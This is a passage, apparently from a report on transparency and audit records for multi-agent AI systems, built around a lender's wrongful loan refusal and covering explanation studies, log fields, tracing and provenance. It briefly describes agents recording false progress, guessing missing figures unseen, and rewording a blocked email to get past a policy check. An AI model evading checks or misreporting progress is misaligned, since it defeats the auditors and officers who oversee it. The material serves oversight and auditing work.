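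Participants' views on explainability differed, and Naik and colleagues sorted them by audience. Developers want to see the inner workings so that they can find faults, and one wanted to know what information an agent has whenever it makes a decision. Users need to know what the system can and cannot do, and would rather have a short explanation and proof that it works than a transcript. For governance, which includes compliance and auditing, participants wanted to be able to trace an answer back to its data and to have documents describing each model's training data and known weaknesses.

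Because no single document suits all three audiences, the lender should produce its letter, the officer's screen and the inspector's file separately, but from the same record.

The "catch-22" in the title concerns when to build transparency into a system. One participant considered transparency essential for a business to rely on such a system, but said potential adopters first want to know whether it works at all. Work on transparency may therefore not start until people already depend on the system. Another participant observed that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late for the cases that matter, because nobody can recover an input context that the system never stored.

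The study is a better guide to what builders think than to what other people need. All participants worked for one company, and the "users" in their answers were mostly people they imagined or built for. Naik and colleagues interviewed no refused applicants, patients or outside auditors, and they leave healthcare, finance and law to future research. They collected opinions about transparency but did not test whether any particular display or document improves understanding.

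### Summaries that open into detail

A summary that opens into more detail on request can serve several readers from the same record. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a display for developers who diagnose failed runs. The top layer shows the orchestrator's plans, the actions in each plan, and whether each action succeeded. Clicking on an action lists the operations the agents carried out for it, with a short result for each. Clicking on an operation opens the original log.

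Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 developers and four failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and execute code. Each developer examined one run with DiLLS and another with an ordinary chronological log, spending up to 20 minutes on each. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and their average confidence was 4.5 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.4 with the log. Three developers examined each run in each condition, and all three agreed on 58 per cent of the reported failures with DiLLS, compared with 20 per cent with the log.

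There was no answer key, however, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. Agreement may have risen partly because the display drew everyone's attention to the same places. Some of the display's content comes from the agents' own reports of their progress, which can be wrong. One developer saw that the agents had recorded progress on a step that had achieved nothing new, and found out why by opening the details.

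The lender could lay out the officer's screen the same way, with the assessors' findings at the top, the evidence for each finding underneath, and the full messages at the bottom. A busy officer may never open the lower layers, so any figure that could reverse the decision should appear at the top, with its source and the period it covers.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard file for each decision, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains:

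- a summary of the plan, including the options the agent rejected
- references to the evidence it retrieved
- the inputs, outputs and errors of its tool calls
- any safety rules that took effect and any differences in treatment between groups
- signatures and times
- an estimate of the energy and computing used

An applicant would see a plain-language summary drawn from the packet, a developer would see the full trace, and an auditor would see the signed evidence. In a team, each agent can produce its own packet, and links between the packets show how the agents reached the result.

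Raza and colleagues also suggest an automatic check that would hold a decision and alert a person if a signature is missing, the packet does not match the logs, the agents strayed too far from their plan, or the gap between groups is too large. They have not tested the packet on readers. The check would not have stopped the lender's refusal, because the agents followed their plan and the logs were intact. The lender would have to add fields for the source and period of each figure and for the rule that combined the assessors' findings.

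### Where disagreement and doubt must stay visible

Summaries can easily leave out disagreement and doubt. For example, the summary the officer read, "Two of three assessors advise refusal", omitted the vendor's "borderline" rating. The packet's listed contents include rejected plans but no separate entry for an agent's dissent or uncertainty.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows that users can miss it when an agent replaces missing information with a guess. In the study, 12 employees of a technology company used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the youth price and had estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

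In a second study, the researchers tried a display that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One ranked this display first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the others conveyed only confidence.

For the lender, this means the orchestrator must pass on any dissenting finding with its reason, and mark every value that an agent estimated or could not find. The officer should see both before signing. An applicant does not need every doubt an agent expressed, but she should know if the assessors disagreed, because a close decision may be worth contesting. Confidence percentages need more care. One builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed had shown users the models' own confidence estimates. Such a number helps only if someone has checked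 it against results and found, for example, that about nine in ten of the findings marked "90 per cent" were correct.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The officer at the lender read a fluent justification and approved a wrong decision. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this reaction is common. The researchers asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

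| What people saw | Answers accepted | Correct judgements | Average time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 seconds |
| Explanation by a language model | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistake. The averages imply that people with the explanation accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with about 26 per cent for those with the article and 19 per cent for those with the paragraphs. The effect was strongest when an answer was a list or a summary, which is the kind of output agents pass to one another. An organisation that measured only speed and satisfaction would still have chosen the explanations. People trusted the explanations no more than the other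 groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, and they were no less confident in their own judgement.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar with records of an agent's steps. In their second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using a flowchart of the process, a text with citations, or the list of requirements and assumptions. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citations and 65 per cent with the list. The displays covered different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. In a third study, also with 12 people, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When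 they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

The evidence is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5 per cent when they also saw a language model's explanation. When the AI was wrong, they still answered correctly 47.5 per cent of the time with the explanation, up from 27.5 per cent without it, so the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI.

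The most likely reason for the difference is that the LSAT readers could check each step of the explanation against the question, which contains the facts needed to answer it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the people who saw only a model's justification could not open the article. The lender's officer also had the agents' conclusions but not the tax papers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that teach them how reliable the AI is. The officer needs the evidence when a refusal depends on one misread figure.

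Earlier research on people supervising several machines at once fits this account. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended plans. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants chose better when the display also showed the agent's reasons, and better still when it added expected outcomes and uncertainty, without a heavier workload. But they also had outside information, such as the commander's intentions, that could reveal a bad recommendation. Irons and colleagues draw on the same line of research to explain their result, noting that automation that gathers information usually helps people, but automation that recommends a decision can leave them less able to notice errors.

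### Whether explanation is needed at all

If explanations can mislead, perhaps a high-stakes system should be judged on whether it works rather than on whether anyone can explain it. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. Because medical theories have often been wrong, London argues that carefully testing a system's results can matter more than explaining how it produces them.

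Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map on a chest X-ray may show which area influenced a model, but not whether the model responded to a sign of disease or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume it was a sign of disease. The researchers think such methods can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but would rely on thorough validation in different settings for decisions about individual patients.

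Validation is essential for the lender too, but it is weaker in credit because a lender rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. High average accuracy can also hide a group for whom the system always fails. If 100 of 10,000 applicants had just become self-employed, the lender's system could be wrong about all of them and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

A good score can even depend on a dangerous pattern. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues described models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was true in the data because hospitals had given the asthma patients more intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, some patients with asthma could have died. Testing on more records from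 the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers found it because one of their models was simple enough to read.

Another reply to London is that people are entitled to challenge decisions about themselves, however well the system performs on average. Ploug and Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that this requires letting patients find out how the system used their data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the doctors. Validation results provide only part of this information. Learning that the lender is usually right would do little for the refused applicant, but she could correct the income figure in minutes if she saw it.

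The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for such decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the original. For data in meaningful columns, such as ages and payment histories, she finds that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

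Rudin's argument applies to part of the lender's system. A language model is a reasonable choice for reading tax papers in many formats, but not for dividing an income by twelve and comparing it with a limit. Ordinary code could do that with a formula anyone could inspect. The lender could also replace the orchestrator's loose count of votes with a written rule. Neither change would have helped this applicant, because a transparent formula would still have divided 27,000 by twelve. The lender would still have to show her and the officer where that figure came from and how many months it covered.

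## Recording enough for an audit to reach a verdict

To show where an income figure came from, the lender needs a record of what its agents did with the applicant's papers. It cannot keep everything, and even a large log may lack the detail an auditor needs. The lender can decide what to record by first deciding what an auditor should be able to state after examining a disputed decision.

### The five parts of a verdict

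Nian and colleagues define an audit verdict as having five parts: V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under examination, c is the context in which it happened, ν (nu) is the finding that the action complied with or violated a particular rule, r is the people and components responsible, and σ (sigma) is the protection the record had against later changes.

For the refused applicant, the verdict might read as follows. The document reader reported nine months of earnings as "annual income: 27,000" (s). A first attempt to open the papers had failed, and three assessors later worked from the figure (c). The reported figure violated the lender's rule that anyone with less than a year of earnings needs a full-year estimate (ν). The orchestrator had assigned the task under instructions that the head of lending approved (r). The log was in an ordinary database that administrators could edit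 without leaving a trace (σ).

Each part of the verdict depends on a separate condition:

| Condition | What the auditor can establish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log shows that the document reader opened a file, but not which file or what was in it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | The log shows the letter going out, but not that the officer had rejected an earlier draft |
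| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rule | The log contains an approval, but does not identify the letter the officer approved |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The log names the vendor's agent, but not the agent that sent it the applicant's data |
| Evidence integrity | How far to trust the record | An administrator could have added the approval after the applicant complained |

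Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook, because a log can describe every action accurately and still omit what led up to it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the two main actions, a database query and the final email, the auditor cannot tell a routine email from one that got around the check.

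A failure in one condition can undermine others. If anyone could have altered the record, the auditor cannot rely on any of it. If the log omits an action or phase, the auditor cannot check rules about it. An auditor may be certain that an agent broke a rule without knowing who gave it the task, so responsibility has to be established separately.

Nian and colleagues considered whether the list needs a sixth condition. They treat speed of detection as part of policy checkability, and privacy as a limit on what to record. But they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough, and they expect that robots or real-time systems might need more. The list also takes the lender's rules as given, so a system could comply with every rule and still treat applicants unfairly.

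### Which events to log

The lender should log every event that could have changed the decision or that shows who allowed it.

| Event | Example at the lender | What the entry must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The document reader opens the tax papers | The full request, and the text or error that came back |
| Message | The document reader sends its summary to the orchestrator | The full text, the sender and the recipient |
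| Delegation | The orchestrator asks the vendor's agent for a rating | The task, the data that went with it, and any limits on their use |
| Approval or refusal by a person | The officer approves the letter | The person, the exact version of the letter, and what was on the screen |
| Blocked action | Software stops a letter that has no approval | The attempted action and the rule that stopped it |
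| Retry or fallback | The document reader tries again after a timeout | The failed attempt, its cause, and what changed the next time |
| Change of model or prompt | The lender gives the document reader a new model | The old and new versions, the time, and the person who authorised the change |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a similar scheme in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The scheme has separate types of record for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permissions. An agent's permissions can change during a run, for example when a person approves an extra step or a permission expires. The records of these changes, read in order, show which permissions the agent had at any moment. Like the European draft standard on logging,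 the scheme also covers steps that should have happened but did not, such as a request for a person's approval.

### The fields of an entry

Whatever the event, an entry needs the time, the agent, the versions of its model, instructions and tools, its input context, the arguments, the result and the authority for the action. Arguments are the details an agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of a letter. Here is a complete entry for the moment when the lender's decision writer sends the refusal:

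| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Tool call, step 20 of run 4471 |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:32:07 |
| Agent | Decision writer |
| Versions | Model release of 9 November; instructions, version 12; letter tool, version 3 |
| Input context | Stored copy 4471-20, containing the instructions, the orchestrator's summary, the draft letter and the notice of approval |
| Arguments | Action: send letter. Recipient: applicant 80213. Letter: 4471, version 2, with its digital fingerprint |
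| Result | The mail service accepted the letter at 14:32:09 |
| Authority | Approval 977, in which officer 17 approved version 2 of letter 4471 at 14:29:51 |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the text, so it changes if the text does. It lets an auditor confirm that the officer approved the same letter the applicant received. The approval also needs its own entry, which the case-management system should write because an agent could output the number of an approval that never took place.

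Standard logging tools may leave out much of this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tools not to record a model's instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often long and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. A default log could therefore show that the decision writer used the letter tool at 14:32, but not which letter it sent or to whom. The conventions suggest storing the full content elsewhere and putting a reference in the log, as the entry above does with the input context. The lender can then restrict access to the applicant's papers without hiding the rest of the log. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, so the lender should check what the current version recommends recording.

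Audit standards can also omit arguments. The IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) lists the minimum audit fields in a draft on agents' permissions, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow it, and the time. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the minimum fields in an IETF draft from September 2026 include the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

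Agent records also commonly omit who authorised an action. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies for *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less often permissions or the agent's stated reasoning. Software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to design the link between the call and the permission behind it. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the gap exists because developers build these records to reproduce failures and score tasks, neither of which requires knowing who authorised a message's recipient or who can retract the message.

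### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The lender has a rule that no refusal may go out without the officer's approval. To check it, an auditor needs six fields. Three come from the step that sends the letter: the type of decision, the version of the letter and the time. The other three come from the approval: the officer's identity, the version the officer approved and the time.

Suppose the case-management system records which application an approval belongs to, but not which version of the letter. If the decision writer revised the letter on the day of the approval, the auditor can't tell whether the officer approved the version that went out. At 1,000 refusals a month and 20 log entries for each, the lender would collect 20,000 entries a month but couldn't prove compliance for any refusal. More entries of the same kind would not help, because the approval needs an extra field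 that records the letter's version.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. An auditor can decide whether the system complied with a rule only if every field the rule requires appears in the record of at least one step that bears on the rule. If any required field is missing from all of those steps, the outcome is "undecidable" (⊥) rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows directly from the definition of a decidable rule, and they do not present it as a deep result.

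Many rules can depend on the same field. If the log does not record which officer gave each approval, the auditor cannot check that only trained officers approve refusals, that nobody decides on a relative's application, or that a different officer handles each appeal. If the missing detail was not recorded elsewhere, nobody can add it later. The lender should therefore write down its rules and list the fields each one needs before designing the log.

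The proposition covers rules that software can check from fields. A rule such as "the letter must be fair to the applicant" requires judgement, so no list of fields is enough to decide whether it was met.

It also leaves open what to conclude when an approval is absent. Zhao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, examine this question with a constructed example. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm says a person approves every such email. Its policy requires each email to have a permission that names the recipient and the attached file. A person must approve the permission in advance, and it is stored on a separate server.

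For one email, the agent's log, the permission server and the mail system all agree, so the email complied. For another, the agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm, but the server has no permission for it. If the server's records for the period are complete, the email violated the policy, whatever the user meant by the click. For a third email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour when it moved its data. Permission may have existed, so the auditor must answer "undecidable" and report the lost log as a fault in record-keeping. The agent's configuration can't settle any of these cases, because a setting that requires approval does not prove that anyone gave it.

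One proven exception disproves the claim that a person approves every email. Confirming it takes much more, because the auditor also needs evidence that no email is missing from the record. For the lender, the mail service's own list of letters could provide this. If that list shows 1,000 refusals in a month and the agents' log shows 998, the auditor cannot yet confirm that an officer approved every refusal, even if all 998 have valid approvals.

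### Scoring the lender's record

Nian and colleagues define measures for each condition. Most are simple fractions, but they require knowing what actually happened, because a log doesn't show how many events are missing from it. The lender can calculate them in a test run where engineers track every step by other means.

Suppose the lender reruns the refused application as a test. The run has 20 steps relevant to the lender's rules, across seven phases. The original log contains the agents' full messages but omits failed tool calls, and the officer's review is stored in another system.

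| Phase | Steps that took place | Steps in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt to open the documents | 2 | 0 |
| Reading the documents and writing the summary | 3 | 3 |
| The lender's two assessments | 4 | 4 |
| The vendor's assessment | 4 | 2 |
| Combining the findings and drafting the letter | 3 | 3 |
| The officer's review | 2 | 0 |
| Storing the decision and sending the letter | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

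Action coverage is the share of relevant steps that left any trace in the record, here 14 of 20, or 70 per cent.

Record fidelity measures how useful those traces are. For each recorded step, the lender divides the number of fields it kept by the number needed to reconstruct the step's effect, and averages the results. Suppose every step needs five fields: the time, the agent, the type of action, the arguments and the result. The log has all five for ten messages, but only the first three for four tool calls. The average is (10 × 1 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 14, or 89 per cent. A log that kept only the tool name for every step would have full coverage but very low fidelity.

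Phase coverage is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the record. The failed attempt and the officer's review are missing, so coverage is five out of seven, or 71 per cent. Gap burden counts the steps or the time in the missing phases, here four steps. It distinguishes a log that lacks one brief phase from a log that lacks one with a thousand steps. In real cases, an auditor may not know whether a phase is missing from the log or never took place, and neither measure solves this problem. Markers at the start and end of each phase would help.

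To find the share of decidable rules, the lender tests five of its rules against the log:

| Rule | Result with the original log | Result with the improved log |
|---|---|---|
| Every assessor must report before the decision | Complied | Complied |
| The affordability assessor must advise refusal above the 50 per cent limit | Complied | Complied |
| Income for part of a year requires a full-year estimate | Undecidable | Violated |
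| No refusal may go out without the officer's approval | Undecidable | Complied |
| The applicant must receive the version the officer approved | Undecidable | Complied |

The original log has enough information to check only two of the five rules, and the system complied with both. The agents broke one of the other three, but an inspector using this log would find no violations.

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant steps for which the record shows the whole chain of responsibility, from the agent that acted to the person whose authority it used. The ten messages have a complete chain. For the tool calls, the record shows only the agent that made them, and six steps are missing from the record, so the score is 10 of 20, or 50 per cent.

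The lender then improves the log by recording failed attempts, adding the officer's review from the case-management system, turning on logging of arguments and results, attaching an authority to every tool call, and requiring a period for every income figure. The lender still cannot see two steps inside the vendor's agent.

| Measure | Original log | Improved log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 70% | 90% |
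| Record fidelity | 89% | 100% |
| Phase coverage | 71% | 100% |
| Gap burden | 4 steps | 0 steps |
| Share of decidable rules | 40% | 100% |
| Attribution completeness | 50% | 90% |

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if it reaches a minimum level on each of these measures and on a scale for how well the record is protected against changes. Each organisation has to set the levels itself, and there is no research yet on what they should be. Averages are a poor guide because they give all steps and fields equal weight. The original log scored 89 per cent for fidelity even though it did not record who received the refusal letter. The lender would do better to require a perfect score for the few steps that can harm an applicant and accept lower scores for the rest.

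The scores also depend on which rules are tested. A company could reach 100 per cent by testing only rules that its log already supports, so an auditor should ask who wrote the list of rules and what it leaves out.

### Logs that look complete

An auditor rarely has an independent count of the steps, and a log can mislead even if every entry is accurate. One reason is that software often records only that a process ended normally. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a study of 8,199 runs of an agent that answers questions about databases. In 2,204 runs the model simply stopped, and in 1,405 of these it had not answered the question. The system still marked such runs "succeeded" because nothing had crashed. In another case, a log of the test program's requests showed 48 completed runs in one minute,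 although none had taken place.

Leaving the arguments of tool calls out of a log caused a longer delay. The log gave a reason code for each of the 14,008 calls the system had rejected and named the fields at fault, but it deliberately omitted what the model had written, to keep the model's text out of the official record. For ten days, the researchers could see that a required field was absent but not where the model had put the information instead, so the server's faults looked like the models' mistakes. When they temporarily saved the arguments, they found five faults in the server. One tool required a field that a related tool prohibited, and the server then failed the run because the field was missing. Five changes to the server raised the scores of six models by 6 to 21 points out of 30.

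A log can also record an agent's account of an event instead of the event itself. If the lender's log keeps only the orchestrator's one-line summary and not the three findings behind it, nobody can discover later that both refusals came from the same figure. Some tools even fill gaps with a model's guesses. Wang and colleagues describe one that reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. These reconstructions may help an engineer, but the lender should label them as later interpretations and store them apart from the original entries.

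The lender should save each finding when the assessor sends it, and record each tool call at the tool. Similarly, in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, tools and outside services record requests as they receive them, rather than as the agent reports them.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. AI models and a panel of people then read records of test runs. They could name what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best reader noticed only half of the changes that the researchers had secretly made to the records. A convincing explanation based on a log therefore doesn't show that the log is accurate. Checking the log requires a second record from a source the agent's software does not control, such as the mail service's list of letters.

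### Indirect evidence from open-source projects

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to find out how far existing systems are from being auditable. Their scanning program, Agent Audit, reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or steal data.

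Nian and colleagues call these security problems only indirect evidence about auditability. They argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible for some flaws. If agents do not verify one another's identity, for example, a log may name the wrong agent. But a tool that accepts a dangerous command can still record it accurately, and a secure system may keep no useful log. The scan also examined code without running it, so it could not show what records the projects produce in use.

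The number of findings is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence category. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the program, an automatic check classified 615 of 680 initial findings as probable false alarms. Many of these concerned broad permissions that OpenClaw's developers had deliberately granted to extensions. The same group developed the scanner and the theory it supports, and has not yet fully audited a working system. A direct test would be to run the six projects on known tasks and calculate the measures above.

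### The history of a model and the record of a run

An older approach to audit records follows the model from training to retirement. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of events such as registering a dataset, starting training, evaluating a model, releasing it, and changing the prompts in use. Each entry identifies who or what acted and which model, dataset and deployment the event concerned. The log also records human decisions, including approvals, formal statements that the model meets a requirement, and waivers, which permit an exception for a limited time or purpose.

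In one of Ojewale and colleagues' scenarios, which resembles the lender's case, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that staff later tell the customer was unsuitable. The log would show which version of the model was in use, with which prompts, and who had approved it. But they acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received that advice.

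Nian and colleagues rate this design highly for protection against changes but consider it incomplete for agents, because its event types do not cover tool calls, delegation, retries or approvals within a run. Ojewale and colleagues do log requests to a model in use, but they prefer fingerprints and shortened versions to full text, to protect privacy and reduce volume. They also recommend linking a model's outputs to the decisions that rely on them, but leave the details for systems with several components to future work.

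The lender needs both kinds of record. The run's record would show that the document reader misreported the income. The model's history could show that the lender had replaced the document reader's model three weeks earlier, and that a manager had waived testing the new one on people with less than a year of earnings. The version numbers in each entry connect the two records. Without the model's history, the lender could correct this applicant's file but might not realise that it also needed to recheck every newly self-employed applicant since the change.

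### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues suggest that developers publish a short form, the Auditability Card, with one question for each of the five conditions and another about missing logs. With its improved log, the lender could fill it in like this:

| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | All messages and tool calls of its own agents, with arguments and results, but nothing inside the vendor's agent |
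| Which phases does the record cover? | All seven, including failed attempts and the officer's review, though it shows only the request and reply for the vendor's assessment |
| Which rules can software check from the record? | The five rules on the lender's list, but not whether a letter is fair or clear |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | From each of the lender's own agents back to the head of lending |
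| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing yet, as administrators can edit the database |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The mail service has its own list of letters, but there is no second copy of the input contexts |

The card is useful mainly because it exposes gaps that a general promise of "full logging" would hide. It does not prove the answers are true, and it sets no minimum standard. An auditor should pick a few past decisions and ask the lender to produce the records the card describes. The lender could ask its vendor for the same form before renewing the contract, then request the complete record behind one "borderline" rating.

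## Linking the records of different agents

Even if the vendor hands over the complete record behind its "borderline" rating, the lender still has to link it to the other records of the refusal. Entries are spread across the orchestrator's log, the case-management system, the vendor's log and the mail service's list of letters. An auditor must work out which entries belong to the same application, the order of events, and which steps relied on which others.

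### Why separate logs do not make a history

Sorting all the entries by time can put them in the wrong order, because computers' clocks differ. The officer approved the letter at 14:29:51, and the decision writer sent it at 14:32:07. If the case-management system's clock had been three minutes fast, the merged log would put the approval at 14:32:51, 44 seconds after the letter went out, and a refusal that complied with the lender's rule would look like a violation.

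Agents also work in parallel. The three assessors start at about the same time, and the system may be handling other applications too, so neighbouring entries are often unrelated. If the affordability assessor reports one second before the fraud assessor, a reader might assume that the fraud assessor had seen the affordability finding.

Shared memory creates the opposite problem, because it can connect two agents that never exchange a message. Suppose the lender gave its agents a common notebook and the document reader wrote in it, "Tax papers cover a full year." The fraud assessor could read that note an hour later, or when the same person next applied. To record this link, the notebook's software would have to log every write and every read, with the version of the note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agents' records and related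 subjects, recommends that each stored note also carry its source, its author and its history of changes. All the memory systems it reviewed had at least partial support for tracing how notes are written and retrieved, but none fully supported handling conflicting notes or checking notes against evidence.

### One identifier for the whole run

Engineers solved part of this problem for websites whose pages depend on many servers. Their method, distributed tracing, passes an identifier along with every request.

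When an application arrives, the lender's software creates a random identifier for the run, and each step in the run gets its own identifier. When one step starts another, it sends the run's identifier and its own with the request. The receiving software copies the run's identifier into its own entries and records the sending step as the parent. Later, a program can collect every entry with the same run identifier and arrange the steps as a tree. Ordinary software should copy the identifiers, because a language model might get a 32-character code wrong.

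For the refusal, the orchestrator's run is at the top of the tree. The document reader, the three assessors and the decision writer are below it, each with its own tool calls underneath. If the vendor's software discards the identifier, that branch ends at the lender's request, and the vendor's steps form a separate tree that is hard to match to the lender's. The officer's review takes place in another system, perhaps a day later, so the case-management system has to store the identifier with the task and attach it to the officer's answer.

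A step's parent is only the step that started it. The orchestrator started both the document reader and the affordability assessor, so the two appear side by side, with no link between the reader's summary and the assessor's calculation based on it. Each step also has only one parent, which can't show that the orchestrator's own summary drew on three findings. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between steps to record these connections, but developers have to add them.

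### What could have influenced what

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks. Event A "happened before" event B if the same agent did A and then B, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from A to B. Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction, even if their timestamps are an hour apart.

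This settles whether the officer's approval came before the letter was sent. The notice of approval was in the decision writer's input context when it sent the letter, so the approval came first, regardless of the timestamps.

Software can track this order with a vector clock, a list with one counter for each agent. An agent adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. The recipient compares the incoming list with its own, keeps the higher value of each counter, and then adds one to its own counter. The table shows this for the orchestrator and two of the lender's assessors.

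| Event | Orchestrator's counter | Affordability assessor's counter | Fraud assessor's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator sends the document summary to the affordability assessor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orchestrator sends it to the fraud assessor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Affordability assessor receives it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Affordability assessor sends its finding | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraud assessor receives the summary | 2 | 0 | 1 |
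| Fraud assessor sends its finding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Orchestrator receives the affordability finding | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Orchestrator receives the fraud finding | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Orchestrator writes its own summary | 5 | 2 | 2 |

One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The affordability finding (1, 2, 0) therefore came before the orchestrator's summary (5, 2, 2). The affordability finding has one higher counter and two lower ones than the fraud finding (2, 0, 2), so the two findings are concurrent. Neither assessor could have copied the other through these messages, although both could have copied a mistake from the document summary.

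The lender may not need vector clocks. Every message passes through its orchestrator, so numbering the orchestrator's messages gives nearly the same information. Vector clocks are more useful when agents talk to one another directly, but the list of counters grows with the number of agents, and every channel has to carry it. If an agent reads a shared notebook without also receiving the writer's counters, the records won't show that it received anything from the writer.

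Even when the order of steps is known perfectly, it shows only that an earlier step could have influenced a later one. For example, the document summary probably contained the applicant's address, which reached the affordability assessor before it did its calculation but did not affect the result. Wang and colleagues therefore do not count order in time as a link. Their scheme attaches times to individual steps, and if two neighbouring steps have no explicit link, nobody has established that one relied on the other.

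### The refusal as a provenance graph

A provenance graph records what each result came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such graphs. PROV has three kinds of node. Entities are things such as documents and figures, activities are events such as reading a document, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for them. Arrows between the nodes show that an activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, or one agent "acted on behalf of" another. The arrows point backwards, from a result to its origins.

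| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | was generated by | Drafting |
| Drafting | used | Orchestrator's summary |
| Orchestrator's summary | was generated by | Combining the findings |
| Combining the findings | used | Affordability finding, fraud finding and "borderline" rating |
| Affordability finding | was generated by | Affordability check |
| Affordability check | used | Document summary |
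| Fraud finding | was generated by | Fraud check |
| Fraud check | used | Document summary and application form |
| "Borderline" rating | was generated by | Vendor's assessment |
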